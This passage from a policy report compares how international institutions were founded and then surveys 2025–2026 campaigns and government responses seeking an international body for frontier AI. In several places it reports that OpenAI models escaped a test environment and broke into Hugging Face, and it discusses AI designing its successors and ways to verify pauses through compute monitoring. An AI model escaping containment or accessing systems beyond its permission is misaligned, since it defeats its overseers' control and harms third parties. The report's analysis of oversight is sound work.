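The nuclear ban treaty is a harder case for the theory. Its 75 members make up more than a third of all states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Finnemore and Sikkink could reasonably reply that the critical states had not joined. But then counting governments is not enough to predict a rush, and observers may disagree about which states are critical until the outcome is known.

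### Political opportunity

Scholars of social movements use the term political opportunity for conditions outside a campaign that make success easier. A shock can make officials look for a new policy. An election can replace the people who were refusing the campaign's demands, as happened in Britain in 1997 before the country joined the supporters of a strong criminal court. When leaders are divided, one side may want campaigners as allies. Campaigners can also create some of the pressure themselves, for example by setting a deadline.

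The idea is plausible, but researchers have had trouble making it precise. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, reviewed two decades of studies and concluded that "some political opportunities matter sometimes", with no agreement on which ones or why. He attributes this partly to inconsistent measurement. For instance, two studies of American equal employment laws disagreed about whether civil rights protest had any effect, but one counted each bill's sponsors and the other scored how comprehensive the bills were.

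Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, tested the effect of allies and public opinion more directly. He compared the number of environmental, anti-nuclear and peace protests in the United States between 1975 and 1995 with government spending on the environment, nuclear power and defence. Protest had little or no effect by itself, and any effect it had depended on having allies in government and favourable public opinion at the same time. Giugni expected peace movements to have the hardest task, because other countries limit a government's choices in foreign policy, and because defence involves its core interests.

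His result is compatible with Knopf's finding that protest made American governments more willing to start arms talks, because a government can open negotiations without changing its defence budget. Kolb lists Giugni's earlier work among the studies that measure outcomes too narrowly. Knopf's measure, willingness to negotiate, is more relevant to campaigns that want an institution.

### Cost, values and gatekeepers

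In *Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010), Busby asked why the same campaign succeeds in one country and fails in another. He compared how the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) responded to campaigns on debt relief for poor countries, climate change, HIV/AIDS and the International Criminal Court. He conducted several hundred interviews over eight years, and deliberately included refusals as well as successes.

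Busby counts a campaign as successful if a country ratified the treaty or approved the money. He chose this test because a leader's announcement is much easier to get than either. He did not try to judge whether governments later kept their promises or whether the campaigners' policy was wise.

He had set out the theory three years earlier in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry*, an article on debt relief. He considered six conditions that might help a campaign and concentrated on three. The others were a calm international situation, an event that focuses attention, and credible information. He thought these explained less of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, since the 1990s were fairly calm for all of them and the unsuccessful ones also had good experts.

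Cost includes money, but also the burden relative to other countries and the political trouble a decision might cause. Fit with national values depends partly on how campaigners present the request. Busby combines the two as follows:

- If the cost is low and the fit is good, the government will probably agree.
- If the cost is high but the fit is good, the decision depends on whether gatekeepers think the value is worth the price.
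- If the cost is low and the fit is poor, the government is indifferent, and one interested official may be enough to carry the proposal.
- If the cost is high and the fit is poor, the government will refuse unless others force it to agree or campaigners find a better argument.

Even in the easy cases, a campaign has to satisfy everyone who can block a decision, and those people may care about different things. In the United States, treaties need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and spending needs the approval of several congressional committees. A British chancellor of the exchequer, by contrast, can usually approve debt relief without much interference from parliament.

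### Why debt relief was easier than climate

Jubilee 2000, which grew out of British churches and charities, asked rich governments to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the millennium. In June 1999 the G7 promised about $27 billion in new relief. Busby measured the cost to each G7 country by its share of the debts owed directly to G7 governments. Because the campaign's main appeal was religious, he measured how well it fit each country by the share of people who described themselves as religious in surveys.

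On this measure, the United States, Britain, Italy and Canada faced low costs and a good fit. Between September 1999 and March 2000, they became the first four to promise to cancel all the debts owed directly to them. Germany, France and Japan followed in April 2000. All three faced higher costs, and France and Japan also had a poorer fit.

The pattern depends on some narrow margins. Busby set the threshold for a good fit at 50 per cent, which separated Britain, at 51.5 per cent, from France, at just under 50. His threshold for costs separated the United States, with 13.8 per cent of the debts, from Germany, with 14.6. He says the general pattern matters more than the exact thresholds, but with only seven countries, reclassifying two or three would change the pattern.

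His account of individual gatekeepers is more convincing, because he traces what persuaded each of them. President Bill Clinton's support was not enough to get the money through a Republican Congress. The singer Bono, who lobbied for the campaign, asked himself, "Who can stop this from happening?" Treasury Secretary Larry Summers accepted the financial argument that poor countries would never repay these debts. Spencer Bachus, a conservative Republican who chaired a House subcommittee, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, responded to the religious argument. Sonny Callahan, who controlled foreign aid spending in the House, gave way because churches complained and supporters had the votes to overrule him. Congress approved $435 million in October 2000.

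Fear of losing votes does not explain this well. The campaign's national rally in April 2000 drew about 6,000 people, and Summers later told Busby that refusing would not have been "a political disaster".

The religious appeal did not work in Japan, where the finance ministry opposed debt relief. Campaigners and other governments instead presented relief as a test of Japan's contribution to the world. This gave the foreign ministry more influence, and a finance official told Busby that Japan tends to support an initiative when the rest of the G7 does. Japan seems to have been persuaded, although the other governments' position also put pressure on it.

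Climate campaigners asked for something much more expensive than debt relief. No G7 country's claims on the poor debtors exceeded 1 per cent of its national income, and cancelling them was mostly a one-off expense. Early estimates put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol at nearly 1 per cent of national income every year. Busby adds in *Is There a Constituency for Global Poverty?* that the cost of debt relief was spread thinly among taxpayers, while limits on emissions threatened the fossil fuel industry, which was organised and politically connected. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* finds that the Clinton administration could not ratify the protocol because of opposition in the US Senate.

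Cost alone does not explain every decision. Japan and Canada ratified the protocol even though they expected it to be expensive, and Busby counts both as evidence that values can outweigh costs. But Canada then failed to cut its emissions as promised and announced its withdrawal in 2011. A government may find an expensive treaty easier to ratify if it does not expect to carry it out, and Busby's test of success cannot distinguish this from ratification by a government that intends to bear the expense.

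### The criminal court in France and the United States

France and the United States both had soldiers abroad and a veto in the UN Security Council, and at the Rome conference both tried to limit the International Criminal Court. A week before the conference ended, Human Rights Watch (1998) criticised France for wanting members to be able to block war crimes cases against their own citizens. France got a narrower concession, the seven-year opt-out from war crimes cases in Article 124. *The road doesn’t stop at Rome*, by the Paris-based human rights federation FIDH, describes the clause as largely the French delegation's work.

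France signed the statute the day after it was adopted. In January 1999 its constitutional court ruled that France would have to amend its constitution before ratifying. Parliament amended it that summer, with the support of the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, and the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin. France ratified in June 2000 and used Article 124 to claim an exemption for war crimes. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government argued that a war crime, unlike genocide or a crime against humanity, could be an isolated act. France gave up the exemption in 2008, according to the University of Nottingham's *República Francesa*.

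The United States voted against the statute, but Clinton signed it on 31 December 2000, the last possible day. He advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until it met American concerns. Helms, who had just supported debt relief, opposed the court and sponsored a bill to protect American soldiers from it. The court threatened American sovereignty, which he valued, and it faced organised opposition from the armed forces, while debt relief had faced no such opponent. George W. Bush's administration withdrew the American signature in its first term, and Jorgensen (2019) describes how it used legislation and agreements with individual countries to obstruct the court.

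Busby explains the difference by values and gatekeepers, the people who could refuse membership. In *Conclusions and the future of principled advocacy*, the last chapter of his book, he argues that campaigners in France and Britain successfully presented membership as a test of international citizenship, which appealed to governments that wanted prestige. The United States had more gatekeepers, but their number probably mattered less than their views, since even Clinton, who signed the treaty, did not want the Senate to vote on it.

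The main rival explanation is that governments join when they risk little by doing so. The United States had far more troops abroad than France, and the exemption in Article 124 reduced the risk for France. Britain is a better test, because it joined without using the exemption and later invaded Iraq alongside the United States. By February 2006, the court's prosecutor had received more than 240 complaints about the war, according to Busby's chapter *The search for justice and the International Criminal Court*. The prosecutor could examine the conduct of British forces but not American ones. He declined to investigate because he did not think the alleged crimes were grave enough.

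So British membership did carry a risk, but the government may not have expected it to matter. According to Deo's (2011) review of his book, Busby found that France and Britain wanted to avoid looking hypocritical and also assumed that their own legal systems would keep their citizens out of the court. If so, they may have seen little risk in joining, and that explains their decision as much as their values do. The political scientist Wayne Sandholtz offers another explanation, that European governments were more willing than the American one to place international rules and courts above national ones. This is hard to separate from Busby's idea of fit.

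Busby does not give campaigners most of the credit. "Some governments may never change no matter how strong a movement is," he told the Strauss Center, his research institute at the University of Texas, in 2010. He added that governments may adopt a campaign's cause in spite of what the campaigners do.

### The cases compared

The table applies these ideas to the main cases in this reference. The years run from the start of an organised campaign, or from the first firm proposal if there was no campaign, until governments adopted the founding treaty or resolution. The cost ratings are rough judgements.

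| Case | Cost to states | Does it need the great powers? | Government sponsor | Triggering event | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Convention | Low | Partly | Switzerland | Battle of Solferino, 1859 | 2 | Rules, but no public body |
| UN human rights commission | Low | Yes, to agree the Charter | United States | Second World War | 1 | Founded |
| Atomic Development Authority | High | Yes | United States | Hiroshima | None | Not founded |
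| World federation | High | Yes | None | Hiroshima | None | Not founded |
| IAEA | Low | Yes | United States | None clear | 3, no campaign | Founded |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | Low | No | Costa Rica, later the United States | End of the Cold War | 30 | Post created |
| Landmine treaty | Low | No | Canada | Weak UN protocol, 1996 | 5 | Ban and a small office |
| International Criminal Court | High | Partly | Trinidad and Tobago, then the like-minded group | Wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda | 3 | Founded, with major hold-outs |
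| Cluster munitions treaty | Low | No | Norway | War in Lebanon, 2006 | 5 | Ban, with major hold-outs |
| IRENA | Low | No | Germany | German coalition agreement, 2002 | 19 | Founded |
| UN Women | Low | No | None; two UN Secretaries-General | UN reform panel, 2006 | 4 | Founded, with less money than campaigners asked |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Low for members | Yes, to disarm | Austria, Mexico, Norway | None clear | 10 | Treaty, but no disarmament |
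| Autonomous weapons treaty | High | Partly | Austria and others | None yet | 13 so far | Talks until 2028 |
| UN parliamentary assembly | Low | No | None | None | 19 so far | Not founded |
| Anti-corruption court | High | Partly | None | None | More than 10 so far | Draft treaty |

### Which conditions recur

Every proposal that succeeded had a sponsor with formal power, either a government or, for UN Women, the UN's own leadership. This is partly true by definition, because only states can found an international institution. The sponsor also usually controlled where the talks took place, which is more informative. Switzerland, Canada, Norway and Germany each invited willing governments to a conference, so opponents could not stop the talks from starting. Austria and its allies support a treaty on autonomous weapons but have not yet done this.

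Governments also tended to commit when they had to give up little. They usually accepted bodies that could advise, publish or coordinate, and bans on weapons they thought they could do without. The International Criminal Court is the exception. Many governments accepted a body that could put their own leaders on trial, though several of the states most exposed to prosecution stayed out.

The great powers' support mattered less for founding a body than for what it could do afterwards. IRENA began without the United States or China and worked. The nuclear ban treaty also began without the great powers, but it cannot disarm countries that have not joined. When a body could not start without them, governments founded it only if the United States sponsored it and it required little of member states, as with the IAEA and the human rights commission.

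Triggering events probably matter less than they seem to. Historians can nearly always find an event shortly before a success, and nobody lists the events after which nothing happened. Hiroshima was the greatest shock in the table, but it led to neither an atomic authority nor a world federation. IRENA needed only an election and a few determined members of parliament. A shock probably helps most when a proposal and a willing government already exist.

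The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to whether governments will commit. They founded IRENA, which a handful of people promoted, but have not founded the anti-corruption court, which hundreds of organisations support.

The speed of a campaign depends on when one starts counting. The International Criminal Court took three years from the founding of the Coalition, but well over a century from Moynier's proposal. A campaign may appear quick because it began after earlier advocates and governments had done much of the work.

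### What so few cases cannot settle

The table cannot show whether low costs or a sponsor matters more, because most cases had both. Eight had low costs and a government sponsor, and all eight produced a treaty or a body. UN Women had low costs and a sponsor inside the UN. Only four cases had one condition without the other. The parliamentary assembly has low costs but no sponsor, and it has not succeeded. The atomic authority, the criminal court and the autonomous weapons treaty had sponsors but high costs, and one of the three succeeded.

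The cases are not independent either. Campaigners against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons copied the landmine campaign, so counting these as three separate successes for one method would exaggerate the evidence for it. The 28 decisions Busby studied, covering four campaigns in seven countries, have a similar problem because the governments watched one another, and several waited for the United States to pay before they gave their own share of debt relief. All seven countries were also wealthy democracies, so his results are weak evidence of how China or Russia decides.

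Nor do the cases give a success rate, because they are mostly the better-known campaigns and some are unfinished.

Only the atomic authority and the world federation both asked a lot of governments and needed all the great powers to take part. These two proposals failed, but they date from the late 1940s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were becoming enemies, so it is impossible to tell how much the timing, rather than the proposals themselves, contributed to their failure.

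## Who is campaigning for an international AI body, and what do they ask for?

Since September 2025, scientists, campaign groups, AI companies and their employees have asked governments for some international control over frontier AI, but they disagree about what kind of institution is needed. Some want a treaty banning superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks), with inspectors to enforce it. Others want a way to slow development when the risks grow, or a board that sets safety standards. The appeals with the most support include little detail about an institution, so governments would have to work out what kind of body would satisfy those appeals.

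### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that no country or company may break. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations at the launch. Its website now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including former presidents of Ireland and Colombia and several leading Chinese researchers.

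The campaign leaves the definition of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats, and does not endorse any in particular. As examples, Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests banning mass surveillance and prohibiting AI systems from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The campaign wants "robust enforcement mechanisms" but does not say who would enforce the red lines. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, describes the campaign's proposed route: some countries draft red lines, scientists publish standards that others can check, international forums endorse them, and a binding treaty follows. The lack of detail probably made the call easier to sign. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* called it unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of American opposition.

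A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter, more drastic statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures by November 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and the institute now reports about 134,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

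The institute also released an American poll in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. An organisation campaigning for a ban chose the questions, so the figure is weaker evidence than an independent poll. The signatories do not all mean the same thing by a prohibition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus and the public had agreed.

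### Lawmakers, protesters and unions

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and concentrates on legislators. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 legislators in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. The paper gives no total for the United States, where a treaty would need the Senate's approval. The British supporters include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, but they are a small minority of Parliament. Supporting a campaign statement is also a much smaller commitment for a legislator than voting for a treaty.

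ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, and says that thousands of these messages helped it win its British supporters. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, cited a series of security failures at AI companies to argue for urgency, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

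PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, demonstrates outside AI companies' offices and at government summits on AI. It wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems and an international agency to enforce the treaty. It has also signed the red lines call, which asks for less.

Most of these campaigns began among people who already worried about AI. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a statement of principles about keeping humans in charge of AI, attracted a wider group. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Unlike most AI safety groups, unions and churches have members who vote. However, most of the signatories are American, and signing general principles does not commit a teachers'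 union to lobby for an international agency.

### How inspectors could check a ban

Campaigners define superintelligence by what it could do. ControlAI, for example, describes it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Inspectors could not use that definition, because they would have to stop a system before it was built. Designers of an inspectorate therefore usually propose monitoring the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure in advance.

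Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that an inspectorate might work because it would have only a few developers to watch. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. Training a model at that scale would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Very few companies could pay the hundreds of billions of dollars this would cost.

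Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five steps:

- Government institutes run the first safety tests on frontier models.
- The existing international network of these institutes expands.
- Governments agree on safeguards at the regular AI summits.
- The agency begins to monitor whether developers keep to the safeguards.
- It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

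A separate agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give each advanced chip a unique number and record it in a register. The blog Continuations compares this with the way the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and argues that chips should be easier to track because they pass through only a few suppliers. Inspectors could visit declared data centres and demand entry at short notice if something looked wrong.

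Such an agency would need a lot of power. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into private buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets, and agree on what happens when a company or state refuses. An agency enforcing a ban would also need authority to stop a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends a treaty that applies only above a set amount of computing power. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits, with authority to pause a project that posed unacceptable risks.

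Critics think the nuclear comparison makes verification sound too easy. Technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that data centres and research spread around the world are far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Belfield's argument also depends on frontier AI remaining extremely expensive. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with far fewer chips, the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites. Inspecting the largest data centres therefore looks feasible, but guaranteeing that nobody is building superintelligence looks much harder.

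### What the AI companies asked for

In June 2026 two of the leading AI developers publicly supported international coordination to slow AI, Anthropic on 4 June and OpenAI later that month. Campaigners could quote these statements, although they came from businesses and are not civil society demands.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might become able to design and build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

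Anthropic promised to research verification and to hold talks with governments, civil society and other companies, but it did not ask for an international organisation. Favaro and Clark said that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a developer that cheated could take the lead.

Four days later, OpenAI did ask for an organisation. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the world should "ultimately" have an international organisation to coordinate the leading developers and make a catastrophe less likely. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say which governments would join, whether the body could give orders to companies, or, beyond "ultimately", when it should start. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* made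 the two companies' requests sound more alike than they were.

Employees of the AI companies followed in July with a letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help, but did not want a pause.

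The companies' language became stronger after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that calls for a global slowdown.

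There are reasons to doubt how far the companies would go. Semafor noted that both made their June statements while filing to go public, and Enderle called Anthropic's post strategic marketing. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's call for a possible slowdown was in tension with the goal, stated in the same post, of building an automated AI researcher. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the red lines call, which asked for binding rules, when it launched. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is now a signatory.

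Each company also promised to slow down only if its rivals do, so neither has to do anything until governments or competitors act. This is a reasonable position for a company that fears losing to a less careful rival, but it also means the companies may never have to slow down if no agreement is reached.

### A standards board

The clearest recent request for a new institution came from scientists. On 13 October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter responding to the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor and signatory, told BetaKit that the organisers had consulted both AI and security researchers (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

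dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Developers should keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks by default. An international body should set standards for safer ways of connecting them, and record cases in which a model escapes its test environment. Developers should have to report such escapes to the body, which would eventually make them public. The scientists thought voluntary promises were not enough, a month after six companies had made some at the White House, according to CNA.

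A registry of security failures requires much less of governments than an inspectorate does, and a similar arrangement could start with a few willing countries. But it would depend on companies reporting their own embarrassing failures. The letter calls for mandatory reporting but does not specify who would punish a company that failed to report. Penalties would probably have to come from national law.

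Robert Trager of Oxford University offered a more detailed design in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, modelled mainly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 governments created FATF to fight money laundering, in a short paragraph of their 1989 summit declaration. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators work, without sending inspectors into banks, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks then avoid those countries, which pressures their governments to change.

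Trager's AI board could also start with a declaration by heads of government or ministers, so no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. Members would write the board's standards into their own laws. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision. The board would certify the countries that complied. Members could refuse to buy AI products that depended on poorly regulated countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries what they need to make AI, such as Dutch chip-making machines or South Korean memory chips.

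Checking whether a country had the right laws would be easy because laws are public. The board could find out what companies were doing through reports from the firms that rent out computing power, much as FATF relies on banks. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already proposed certifying countries in this way, using FATF and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies as models.

The difficulty is the United States and China, which have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. According to Actualno's summary of the essay, Trager would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules. Either could block a standard it opposed, as Russia did with the wording on autonomous weapons. Trager thinks the board would be worth starting without them, because their companies would still need markets and supplies in Europe, India,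 Japan and elsewhere. That is plausible for ordinary products, but the FATF's threat works best on countries that depend on the financial system more than it depends on them, and the United States and China are harder to threaten with exclusion.

Trager accepts that his board could not detect a secret government programme without chip tracking and inspections. He thinks governments could set up the board within months, and he sees it as preparation for a stronger treaty organisation.

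### The scientific panel and who sits on it

A scientific panel needs the least power. It reviews the evidence and publishes reports, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and leaves decisions to governments. The UN already has one for AI, with 40 members. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the panel warned in July 2026 that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. A panel could give earlier warnings if companies had to share their test results, but it cannot require them to.

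Some campaigners want a say in existing bodies. The UN's AI for Good Global Commission, launched the same month, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. An open letter objected that states and companies should not shape the rules alone. The commission's task is to widen access to technology, so a seat on it would give campaigners little influence over frontier AI.

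The designs compare as follows:

| Institution | Who asks for it | Powers it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN has one | Company data and freedom to publish |
| Standards board | The scientists of October 2026; Trager | Members that put its standards into law, make companies report failures and restrict trade with countries that fall short |
| Body to coordinate a slowdown | OpenAI; Anthropic asks for the means without naming a body | Agreed triggers, and proof that every leading developer has slowed |
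| Inspectorate | Belfield; PauseAI | A chip register, entry to data centres and a penalty for refusal |
| Treaty ban | ControlAI; in effect, the superintelligence statement | All the powers of an inspectorate, plus authority to stop a project and to decide when the ban ends |

### Ban, pacing or standards

Supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing disagree mainly about whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence while developing it. ControlAI says that no method exists to contain such a system, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. On that view, slowing down only postpones the danger, and development would have to stop until the problem is solved. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need more capable AI to do safety research, and a complete halt would stop them from building it. The companies also profit from continuing, but their argument does not depend on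 their motives, and independent researchers could test it.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, takes a middle position. It thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence forever, but it proposes slowing research to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This delay is much longer than any the companies have suggested.

The case for standards rests mostly on what governments will accept. Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. In May, Fortune (2026) published a similar argument that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial equipment already spread around the world. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to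 make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits.

Supporters of a ban could object that certifying a country's rules would make continued development look safe. Standards are also easier to weaken than a prohibition, since a board has to revise them continually and its most powerful members will have companies to protect. But a ban that no great power supports would not stop development, and the call for red lines, the most moderate of the proposed prohibitions, has already faced American opposition.

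Many people support more than one approach. Hinton and Bengio signed the red lines call, the superintelligence statement and the October letter, and Trager also signed the red lines call. This overlap makes it easier for the campaigns to cooperate, but it also means that a government can satisfy some signatories by accepting only the mildest request, a registry of security failures.

### Critics of a new body

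Some critics accept that AI needs international rules but think a new agency is the wrong way to make them. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the problems AI raises vary too much between fields for one agency to handle, and that the UN should update its existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded within a year of the first proposals, and that many people expected several overlapping ones. These objections are strong against a general AI agency but apply less to a body with one narrow job, such as recording AI systems' escapes from test environments, which no existing UN agency does.

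The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* favors a network of national and independent AI safety institutes that share methods and results. It compares such a network to the internet, which is resilient because no single authority runs it. A network is easier to build because each government keeps control of its own institute, but for the same reason it could not make a reluctant country slow down.

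Other critics doubt the danger that the new body would address. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence. If he is right, there is much less reason for a ban or a coordinated slowdown, but there is still reason to record the incidents, because engineers learn from failures by reporting them.

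## How have governments answered the calls for an AI body?

By early December 2026, no international body had power over frontier AI. The UN had a scientific panel and a yearly forum, China had founded its own organisation, and 22 political leaders had asked UN members to explore a new institution. The American government rejected the idea outright.

Governments became much more active after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The evidence links their response more closely to the break-in and to warnings from AI companies than to campaign groups. Campaigners' influence is easiest to trace in national bills, which have little chance of becoming law soon.

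### Bodies planned before the break-in

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel reports once a year and can publish shorter briefs. The Dialogue is a yearly discussion among governments, companies, researchers and civil society, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither can inspect a company, set a binding standard or stop a training run, and both deal only with non-military AI.

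Both bodies grew out of the report of an advisory group appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that their advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, sent the advisers a plan for an international panel, and that the plan informed the advisers' recommendations. The Center sent its plan to the right people before the decision was made, but this is its own account. Canada and France had also announced plans for a similar panel in 2018, so the UN would probably have created one anyway.

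Governments then negotiated the details. The *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, 2025) shows that Norway and Finland took part in these talks with their neighbours, a year and a half before they launched their own initiative.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and founded it on 29 July 2026. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, describes this intergovernmental body as part of China's effort to extend the AI race beyond its borders. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to make Western supplies of chips and AI less dependent on China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

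The break-in cannot have led to any of these bodies, because governments had proposed or created them a year earlier. The red lines call and the statement against superintelligence also came after those decisions, in September and October 2025.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first appeal by a group of national leaders for an international institution to deal with frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

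- Companies should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at launch, but the statement remained open to others. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting of states.

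The leaders only asked states to explore an institution, so they did not start a negotiation. Guterres welcomed the proposal, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), but his term ends on 31 December. Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI, like the one on climate change. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technology stability".

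Campaigners thought the leaders had asked for too little. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted governments to enforce existing laws on hacking and AI, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for cooperation but said every country should license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement.

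The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the country's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal changes. He conceded that the question was fair and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

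### What made the leaders act

The best evidence about the leaders' motives is an interview Støre gave to the Norwegian news agency NTB five days before the launch. He said that warnings from the heads of three large American AI companies had led him to contact colleagues abroad, and that the government would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, also mentions the letter signed by more than 1,000 AI workers, but Støre did not name a campaign group.

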